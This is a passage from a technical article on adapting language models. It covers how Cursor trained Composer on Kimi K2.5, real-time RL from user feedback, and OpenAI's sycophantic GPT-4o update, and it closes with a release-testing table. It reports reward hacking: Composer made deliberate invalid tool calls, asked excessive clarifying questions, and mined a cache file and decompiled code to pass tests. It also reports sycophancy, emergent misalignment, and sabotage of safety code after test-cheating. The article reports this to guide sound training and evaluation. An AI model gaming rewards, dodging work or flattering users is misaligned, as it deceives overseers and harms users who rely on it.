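| Predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 11.75 million | 13.81 million | 14.11 million |

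The knowledge questions came from tasks in which an earlier Composer model had to search the web or read a library's source code. The second test counts wrong characters. The third adds up how improbable the text of Cursor's own codebase is under each model, and no outside company could have trained on that text. DeepSeek won two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored benchmarks of agent work because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much that a base model's score is a poor guide to the final one. Any developer with a body of private text can copy the third test with little compute, because it needs no training.

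Cursor then continued Kimi's pre-training on mostly code, and finished with a short round of SFT. To test whether this stage would help the later reinforcement learning, the team first tried it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different amounts of computation, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it received afterwards. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess.

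Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that continued pre-training teaches the model about libraries and common patterns in code. It doesn't teach the model to write correct code every time, because the training text contains both good and bad programs. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to prefer correct code and to use Cursor's tools.

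### Rewards for correctness and for style

Most of the reinforcement learning took place in simulated projects. Each had a codebase, a task and the same tools as the released product. The model attempted each task several times, and training favoured the better attempts. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, but it has not published the details of the reward, and Cassano declined to describe it in the interview. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which generated the attempts for Cursor, said a check can be as simple as whether the program compiles. Where no such check exists, a language model can grade the result.

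A second set of rewards covered coding style, communication and tool use. For example, the model lost reward for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team added some of these rewards during the run as new behaviors appeared. At one point the model began to put long reasoning into code comments, and at another it used the command line for everything instead of its other tools.

The model also paid a penalty for effort:

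C(x) = ( (1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1 ) / ( k(1 − q) ).

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 3 units of effort to 8 raises the penalty from 2 to 4, while going from 99 to 104 raises it only from 18 to about 18.5. Five extra units therefore add a much larger penalty to a quick fix than to a long investigation, which matches how people experience the delay.

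Combining rewards for correctness and style creates a problem with scale. Like Tinker, Cursor subtracts a group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. Many developers then divide by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor chose not to. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0 because the last fails its tests. The advantages are 0.25 for the first three and −0.75 for the last. In another group, all four programs work but the last has a clumsy comment, so they earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The advantages are now 0.005 and −0.015, which are 50 times smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn both groups' advantages into 0.58 and −1.73, so training would penalize the clumsy comment as much as the broken program.

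These are the results for Kimi and three generations of Composer, all measured with Cursor's own software:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench consists of real tasks from Cursor's engineers, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines. Composer 2 scored close to the 63.9 of GPT-5.4, then one of the strongest closed models, and cost much less to run. Its gain over Kimi is much less certain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug fixes, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi using Moonshot's own software. Cursor's training helped most on the kind of work its customers do, in the software they use. That is a good result for a company that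 sells that software, but it doesn't make Composer 2 a better general model than Kimi.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

The first model Cursor trained on its users' behaviour was Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets an enormous number of user judgements on its suggestions without paying for them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company turned these judgements into rewards in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

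Programmers find wrong suggestions distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion can earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by not showing the second one. Changing the two rewards to 1 − t and −t moves the threshold to t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

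The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. The number of useful suggestions therefore hardly changed, and the product improved because the model got better at withholding suggestions users didn't want.

### The five-hour loop

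Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer and called it real-time RL. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current model and converts their reactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights, then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that nothing has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

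The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. A reward shows whether a particular model's behaviour worked, so it becomes less informative once that model has changed. Jackson and colleagues also warn that training on older data increases the risk of over-optimization.

Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. A customer's request gets only one response, so if the customer is unhappy, the trainer has no other attempts to help show whether the response was poor or the task was impossible. Cursor compensates for this noise with very large batches.

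Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by giving some users a version with the extra training. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor has not published equivalent figures for Composer 2, or margins of error for these. The first two improvements are small, and the reward may have measured nearly the same things, in which case training would be expected to produce some improvement. But the figures come from real customers, unlike the win rate in Tinker's tutorial.

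A small company would struggle to detect changes of this size. Suppose 10% of answers draw a dissatisfied reply, and a new version reduces that by 3.13%, to 9.69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 142,000 answers from each version. A product that gives 1,000 answers a day would take more than nine months to collect them. If the new version halved the rate of dissatisfied replies instead, about 430 answers from each version would be enough. A developer with few users can still learn from their behaviour, but it makes more sense to collect data for months and train once than to run a live loop.

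Live training also can't replace the earlier stages, and Dzhulgakov describes it as the cherry on top. Cassano says people won't use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can collect any feedback. Experimenting on customers is riskier than experimenting in a simulation, because a failure loses their trust rather than some computing time.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer's live training produced two clear cases of reward hacking. In the first, the model learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately. Some of Composer's calls to tools, such as those for reading files, are invalid, and Cursor had been discarding these examples from the training data. Suppose a successful task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call earns 0 because it is discarded. The model therefore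 did better on hard tasks by deliberately making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

The second was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise excessive questions. Without a change, the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. It has not published the new formula.

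In both hacks, the model exploited an option that earned zero reward. Tab also had such an option, making no suggestion, but Cursor wanted the model to use it because a programmer who gets no suggestion carries on typing. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back has lost time. Before training on user behaviour, a developer should list everything the model can do that produces no reward, such as refusing, asking a question or causing an error, and decide what penalty, if any, each one should carry. Tracking how often each one happens also helps, because the average reward can rise while the model does less and less.

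Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but is more likely to be caught, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is very hard to meet, because users may keep an edit that looks right and discover a security hole months later or never. People also tend to reward an assistant for agreeing with them, which contributed to OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in 2025. Users' behaviour is good evidence about faults they can see within the hour or so that Cursor waits for a reaction.

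Models can also exploit rewards based on automated tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes creating tasks by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to rebuild it, with the project's existing tests as the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file from a Python tool and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to recover a programming interface. Both solutions passed the tests without the skill the task was meant to teach. Cursor found them by using AI agents to monitor training.

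### Feedback on a single mistake

A single reward for a whole session does little to correct a small fault. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once in a session with hundreds of valid calls, the final reward barely changes. Composer 2.5 therefore also learned from written hints. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the session just before the mistake. With the hint, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint.

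This resembles the multi-teacher distillation that Lambert describes, except that the teacher is the same model with a better prompt. That makes it attractive to developers who have no stronger model to learn from. It works only for faults that a hint can fix, which a developer can check in advance by adding the hint to a prompt. If the behaviour improves, training may be unnecessary, since keeping the hint in the system prompt may be enough. Training is easier to justify when there are too many hints to fit in every prompt.

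### Did reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the base models solved more of the problems at least once. This suggests that training made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but less able to find some of the rarer ones.

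The usual way to tell the two apart is to compare the average score with the best-of-K score, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in K attempts. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks half the time and never solves the other 60, its average is 20% and its best-of-16 score is 40%. If training makes it solve the same 40 tasks 90% of the time, the average rises to 36% but the best-of-16 score stays at 40%. If both scores rise, the model now solves tasks it used to miss in all 16 attempts.

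Composer 2's scores on held-out tasks, including CursorBench, rose on both measures throughout its reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. The result is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning must trade variety for reliability. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because best-of-K depends heavily on K. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 20%, its chance of solving the task at least once in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 97%. So the best-of-16 score improves greatly even though the model could already solve the task before training.

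Composer also had to learn to use Cursor's tools, because Kimi's makers had not trained Kimi for them. A model that uses an unfamiliar tool wrongly may fail a task 16 times in a row even if it can write the code. Composer also learned to summarise its own work when its context window filled up, so that it could continue with longer tasks. Both skills help users. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning sharpens what continued pre-training has made available, and that early in training it mostly gets the model to act like an expert instead of a student. He called this a personal theory without evidence behind it.

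Sampling the starting model several hundred times on the tasks that only the trained model solves would help settle the question. The disagreement matters less than it seems for planning a project, because both sides expect reinforcement learning to do well on tasks that the starting model solves occasionally. Cursor's result suggests that a company may get somewhat further, provided it can also afford continued pre-training and a very large number of tasks.

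### Permission to build on Kimi

Cursor was slow to say what its models were built on. When it launched the first Composer in October 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that the announcement didn't say whether Cursor had started from an open-weight model. Asked directly, Rush said only that Cursor's main focus was on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Cursor didn't name the base model when it announced Composer 2 either. After others had identified it, Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor on March 20 and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's technical report, published soon afterwards, names the model and describes how the company chose it.

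Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that allows commercial use and modification, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor had announced annual revenue of more than $1 billion in late 2025, or over $80 million a month, so the condition would ordinarily have applied, though the partnership may have included a separate agreement that replaced it. Most developers will never reach either limit, but they should still read the licence before training, because a restriction on the base model also covers everything built on it, and customers may reasonably ask which model is processing their code.

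A developer who trains on user behaviour also needs the users' permission. This is especially sensitive for code, which often belongs to the user's employer. A company that plans to train on how people use its product should say so in its terms before it collects any data.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model can become a provider itself and take on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. A company whose modification uses more than that must document its changes, have a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the data it added, but these duties cover only the modification. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new law, so a developer near it should check the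 current guidelines.

Kimi K2.5 shows how the calculation works. Moonshot has reported training it on about 30.5 trillion tokens, counting the earlier Kimi K2 model that it grew out of. With 32 billion parameters in use for each token, the standard formula gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is about 2 × 10²⁴, enough compute to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, this would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours and cost $2.7 million at $2 an hour.

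Cursor may well have exceeded this threshold. It hasn't published Composer 2's total compute, but Cassano describes the continued pre-training alone as close to the scale of pre-training. According to a DEV Community post, *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7...*, "85% of compute budget went to training and RL". If this means that Cursor's own work accounted for 85% of all the computation behind Composer 2.5, and Moonshot's for 15%, Cursor used 5.7 times as much as Moonshot, or 17 times the threshold. The total would then be about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and imposes further duties. But the post doesn't explain the figure, which could also describe how Cursor divided its own budget.

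Ordinary projects use far less than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the legal threshold. InstructGPT's tuning took 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training. The Llama model adapted to South-East Asian languages was trained on 200 billion extra tokens, or 1.3% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta reports for Llama 3. A developer who can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fixed limit instead, which for most models is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² operations. The short Tinker run needed about 5 × 10¹⁸, less than a 6,000th of that. The fixed limit can be much stricter for larger projects. The South-East Asian Llama took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, so it would exceed the fixed limit despite being far below a third of the original. A published token count for the base model is therefore useful legally as well as scientifically, because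 a developer can use it to estimate the original compute and avoid the fixed limit.

### From Kimi to Grok

Cursor planned to depend on other companies' base models only temporarily. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that starting with an open model let Cursor give users something useful quickly and learn the earlier stages of training later. He hoped that the next versions would use Cursor's own base. The obstacle was computing power. Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, but when it announced a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceX in April 2026, it described itself as "bottlenecked by compute". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

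Composer 2.5, the next release, used the same Kimi checkpoint. At the same time, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that this model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 智东西. Truell expected to release it within weeks.

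Three weeks later, on July 8, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) describes it as the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Given the timing, this was very likely the model Truell had described, although Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't say that it was trained from scratch. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering both code and the way developers work with agents. It also included scientific papers and other professional work, because Grok 4.5 was no longer meant only for programming. CursorBench had been useful because no model had seen Cursor's codebase, so Cursor left the benchmark out of its published results after discovering that the training data accidentally included a copy of that code.

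SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the product had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Further training was still improving Cursor's models when the company changed course. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and they scored 73.7 and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But adaptation could not let Cursor choose the model's architecture and size, control all of its training data, or become independent of Moonshot's decisions about future releases. Those things matter to a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and they cost far more than a better coding assistant does.

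Dzhulgakov thinks that every company with an AI application should train a model on its own product. Fireworks sells the infrastructure for doing so, which is a reason to treat his advice with caution, and few companies have Cursor's volume of feedback or its staff. But the order in which Cursor worked also makes sense for much smaller firms. It started with a product and users, then adapted an open model, and trained its own base model only once someone else's computers were available. When Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor kept selling the adapted model, Composer 2.5, at a quarter of Grok 4.5's price for input and less than half its price for output, and promised more models of Composer 2.5's size.

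## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tuning that made a model worse

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. Part of the model's training reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Cursor also learned from its users, but programmers often find out quickly whether code works, while people who ask a chatbot about their own ideas and decisions may never find out whether the advice was good.

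OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training as taking a pre-trained base model, then applying SFT and reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have repeated these stages for the update instead of continuing from the previous version. Either way, it was replacing a tuned model that already worked, and anyone who adapts an instruct model also risks making a working model worse.

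### Several small changes at once

OpenAI usually tests small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

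An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.48. At 41%, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.59. Three changes that each cut the primary reward's weight by 13 points would be harmless separately, because the honest answer still wins at 67%. Together they would reverse the ranking, even though the primary reward's scores stayed the same.

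OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts reports a training run without the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Good test results and a bad release

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

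Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users too much, and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Management gave the model's good metrics more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

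The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that one user told the model they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you". Willison (2025) quoted an exchange in which another user proposed selling "shit on a stick", and the model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

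By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and started a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. It published its first account on April 29 and the longer one on May 2.

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. These cases don't establish how often sycophancy caused the crisis, but they show why a developer should test the version it plans to fall back on.

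### People can prefer the worse advice

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes a Stanford study of this preference, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People who answered the same requests said the writer had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the models said this 49 percentage points more often. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

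The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Approval and repeat visits, which had both looked good in OpenAI's A/B tests, can therefore improve while the advice gets worse.

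People don't always reward agreement. In a smaller randomized study from 2024, María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced people's trust in an assistant. Her participants were answering factual questions, and people can recognize flattery as unhelpful more easily there than when they ask about an argument with a friend.

### How reward models learn to favour agreement

Preference data contains the same tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were equal.

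In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They generated 128 responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Half the responses agreed with the mistake and half corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but a model trained to maximise these scores would still learn to agree with many mistakes.

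Reinforcement learning can turn a very slight bias into a large one. Suppose labellers prefer agreement to correction 52.5% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then scores 0.1 more. It follows from the formula behind DPO that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by

exp( 0.1 / β ).

If the starting model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25. At β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 2.72 to 0.68, so the policy agrees 40% of the time. At β = 0.05, it agrees 65% of the time. This calculation assumes that all agreeing answers have the same score and that training reaches the best policy, which real runs may not do.

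The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with a mistake 1% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 raises that to only 2.7%. The danger is greatest on questions where the starting model is undecided.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by having an instruction-tuned model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and rarer where it scored correction higher. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

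Their mathematics is somewhat encouraging for a developer who pays for labels. Whether the reward model favours agreement depends on the average log-odds of labellers' choices, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The nine contribute 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 and the tenth contributes −2.9, so a reward model that fits these choices perfectly will, on average, favour correction. Clear instructions about the worst cases can therefore help out of proportion to how many such cases there are.

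InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's questions, whereas the person who clicks thumbs-up on ChatGPT usually wrote the prompt and may share any mistake in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' clicks therefore makes a model more sycophantic, but they did not test this. A cautious developer could have someone other than the user judge a sample of the conversations that users liked most.

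### Is sycophancy there before the tuning starts?

Base models show some sycophancy too, so RLHF isn't its only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families, including base, SFT, DPO and released versions. A claim such as "I think the answer is B" moved every base model somewhat towards that answer, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without suggesting another, the base models largely kept their answer. Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base did.

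*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that models usually start giving way to objections earlier. It tested 741 saved checkpoints from 30 model lineages by assigning each model a verdict on a moral question and then having the user disagree. In Olmo 3 7B, the tendency to abandon the verdict rose sharply during the later part of pre-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Post-training then increased the tendency in some lineages and reduced it in others. The two studies used different questions, and Huang and Cai supplied the model's first answer instead of letting it choose one. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

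Huang and Cai's most useful result for someone adapting a model is that two models with similar average scores can give way to the user on different questions. In one item, a person says they put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. When the user gave a contrary opinion, the chance that Hermes 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, would abandon its assigned verdict rose from 12% to 94%.

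For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint to predict where the final model would give way removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% when using a different model built on the same base. A published sycophancy score for the starting model, or for someone else's version of it, therefore can't replace testing the tuned model.

### Training against sycophancy

To make GPT-5, released in August 2025, less sycophantic, OpenAI graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and based part of the training reward on the scores. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways,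 so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

A smaller developer can copy the method by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the bias exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the policy less than any other way of preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they haven't tested it in a training run. The method requires a judge that reliably detects agreement. If the judge detects only obvious praise, the policy may learn subtler flattery.

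Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with people. OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that grew worse.

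### Harmless data can weaken safety

Developers usually train instruct models to refuse dangerous requests, and later tuning can weaken that training even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. After tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 32% of the test's dangerous requests, up from about 5%. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the share rose from under 1% to 16%.

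These models are old, and the size of the effect varies with the model, data and settings. But Tülu 3's safety scores also fell during DPO and reinforcement learning, even though Ai2 had deliberately included safety data. A likely reason is that training preserves only the behavior its prompts exercise, which also explains InstructGPT's losses in translation. A dataset of recipes and business emails contains almost nothing that a model should refuse, so training on it rewards the model for complying every time.

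In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding a few hundred examples of safe behaviour, or about 3% of the training data, made tuned LLaMA models substantially safer without a significant loss of ability. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

Safety training in one language may not carry over to another. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) describes training Qwen3 8B with safe answers in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then testing it in ten languages on a set of dangerous requests. The average share of harmful answers fell from 21.7% to 17.1%, but in Javanese, which was not in the training data, it rose from 19.7% to 35.9%. On a second set of requests, the Javanese share fell slightly, so the increase may depend on the type of request. In Swahili, about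 95% of answers were harmful both before and after this training, so a developer who serves Swahili speakers can't count on the safeguards users see in English.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow tuning can also damage behaviour unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The tuned model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, although the training data contained no such statements. On eight questions chosen to reveal the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in intent, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

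The bad code alone was not enough to cause this. In another version of the data, users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the model tuned on it did not become broadly malicious. This suggests that the first model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user dangerous code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this explanation. The team found patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to different characters. One pattern, linked to toxic characters in the pre-training text, became more active in the misaligned models and could be used to predict which models would misbehave. Further tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour, so a developer who catches the problem may be able to fix it with little extra training.

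Emergent misalignment can occur even in small models and from small updates. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. It appeared in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and in a larger one trained with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. A company that checks its examples well is unlikely to include much of this data on purpose, but it could easily collect bad advice from old customer conversations.

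Reinforcement learning carries a related risk when the reward has loopholes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse in other situations, including by sabotaging safety research code. The better first step is to fix the tests, but changing the training prompt also helped. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but misbehaved 75% to 90% less in other situations. This fits the result with the computer-security class, since in both cases the prompt changed what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

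### What to test before release

OpenAI missed the problem because none of its tests measured sycophancy, and its A/B tests measured users' approval, which training had also rewarded. A developer should choose tests that can reveal a problem even when the training reward is high. The developer should run them on the starting model and the tuned one, with the system prompt and settings the product will use. The test prompts should not appear in the training data.

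| What to measure | Prompts | Judge | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended improvement | Real requests from the product | Experts or users who don't know which model wrote each answer | They don't prefer the new model |
| Agreement with mistakes | Factual questions with no opinion, a wrong opinion and a right one | Answer key | The model adopts more wrong opinions |
| Giving way to objections | The same questions, followed by an objection or a neutral remark | Answer key | Objections overturn more correct answers |
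| Personal advice | The same dispute told from each side | People, or an AI judge they have checked | The model more often supports whoever is writing |
| Safety | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that resemble them, in every language served | AI judge from another model family, with people checking a sample | Harmful answers or needless refusals increase |
| Unrelated behaviour | Open questions far from the training task | People reading every answer the AI judge flags | Malicious answers appear and recur on a second run |
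| Older abilities | General knowledge, mathematics and the product's required formats | Answer key or program | The loss matters to users |

Some of these prompts are controls. The prompts with correct opinions are needed because a model could otherwise pass the second test by contradicting everyone. The neutral remark is needed because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Cai found that, at one point in Olmo 3 7B's pre-training, the model abandoned 46% of its assigned verdicts after a neutral remark.

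About 400 prompts per test is a reasonable minimum. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase, a test needs about 290 prompts if agreement with mistakes rises from 20% to 30%, and about 370 if harmful answers rise from 2% to 6%. Smaller changes require more. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 400 requests, its true rate could be as high as 0.75%. With 400 prompts in each of seven tests, two models would write 5,600 answers. At 300 tokens each, those would cost about $1.40 to generate at Tinker's November price for a 9-billion-parameter model. Experts' time costs more, so they should concentrate on disagreements between judges and on the answers that changed most.

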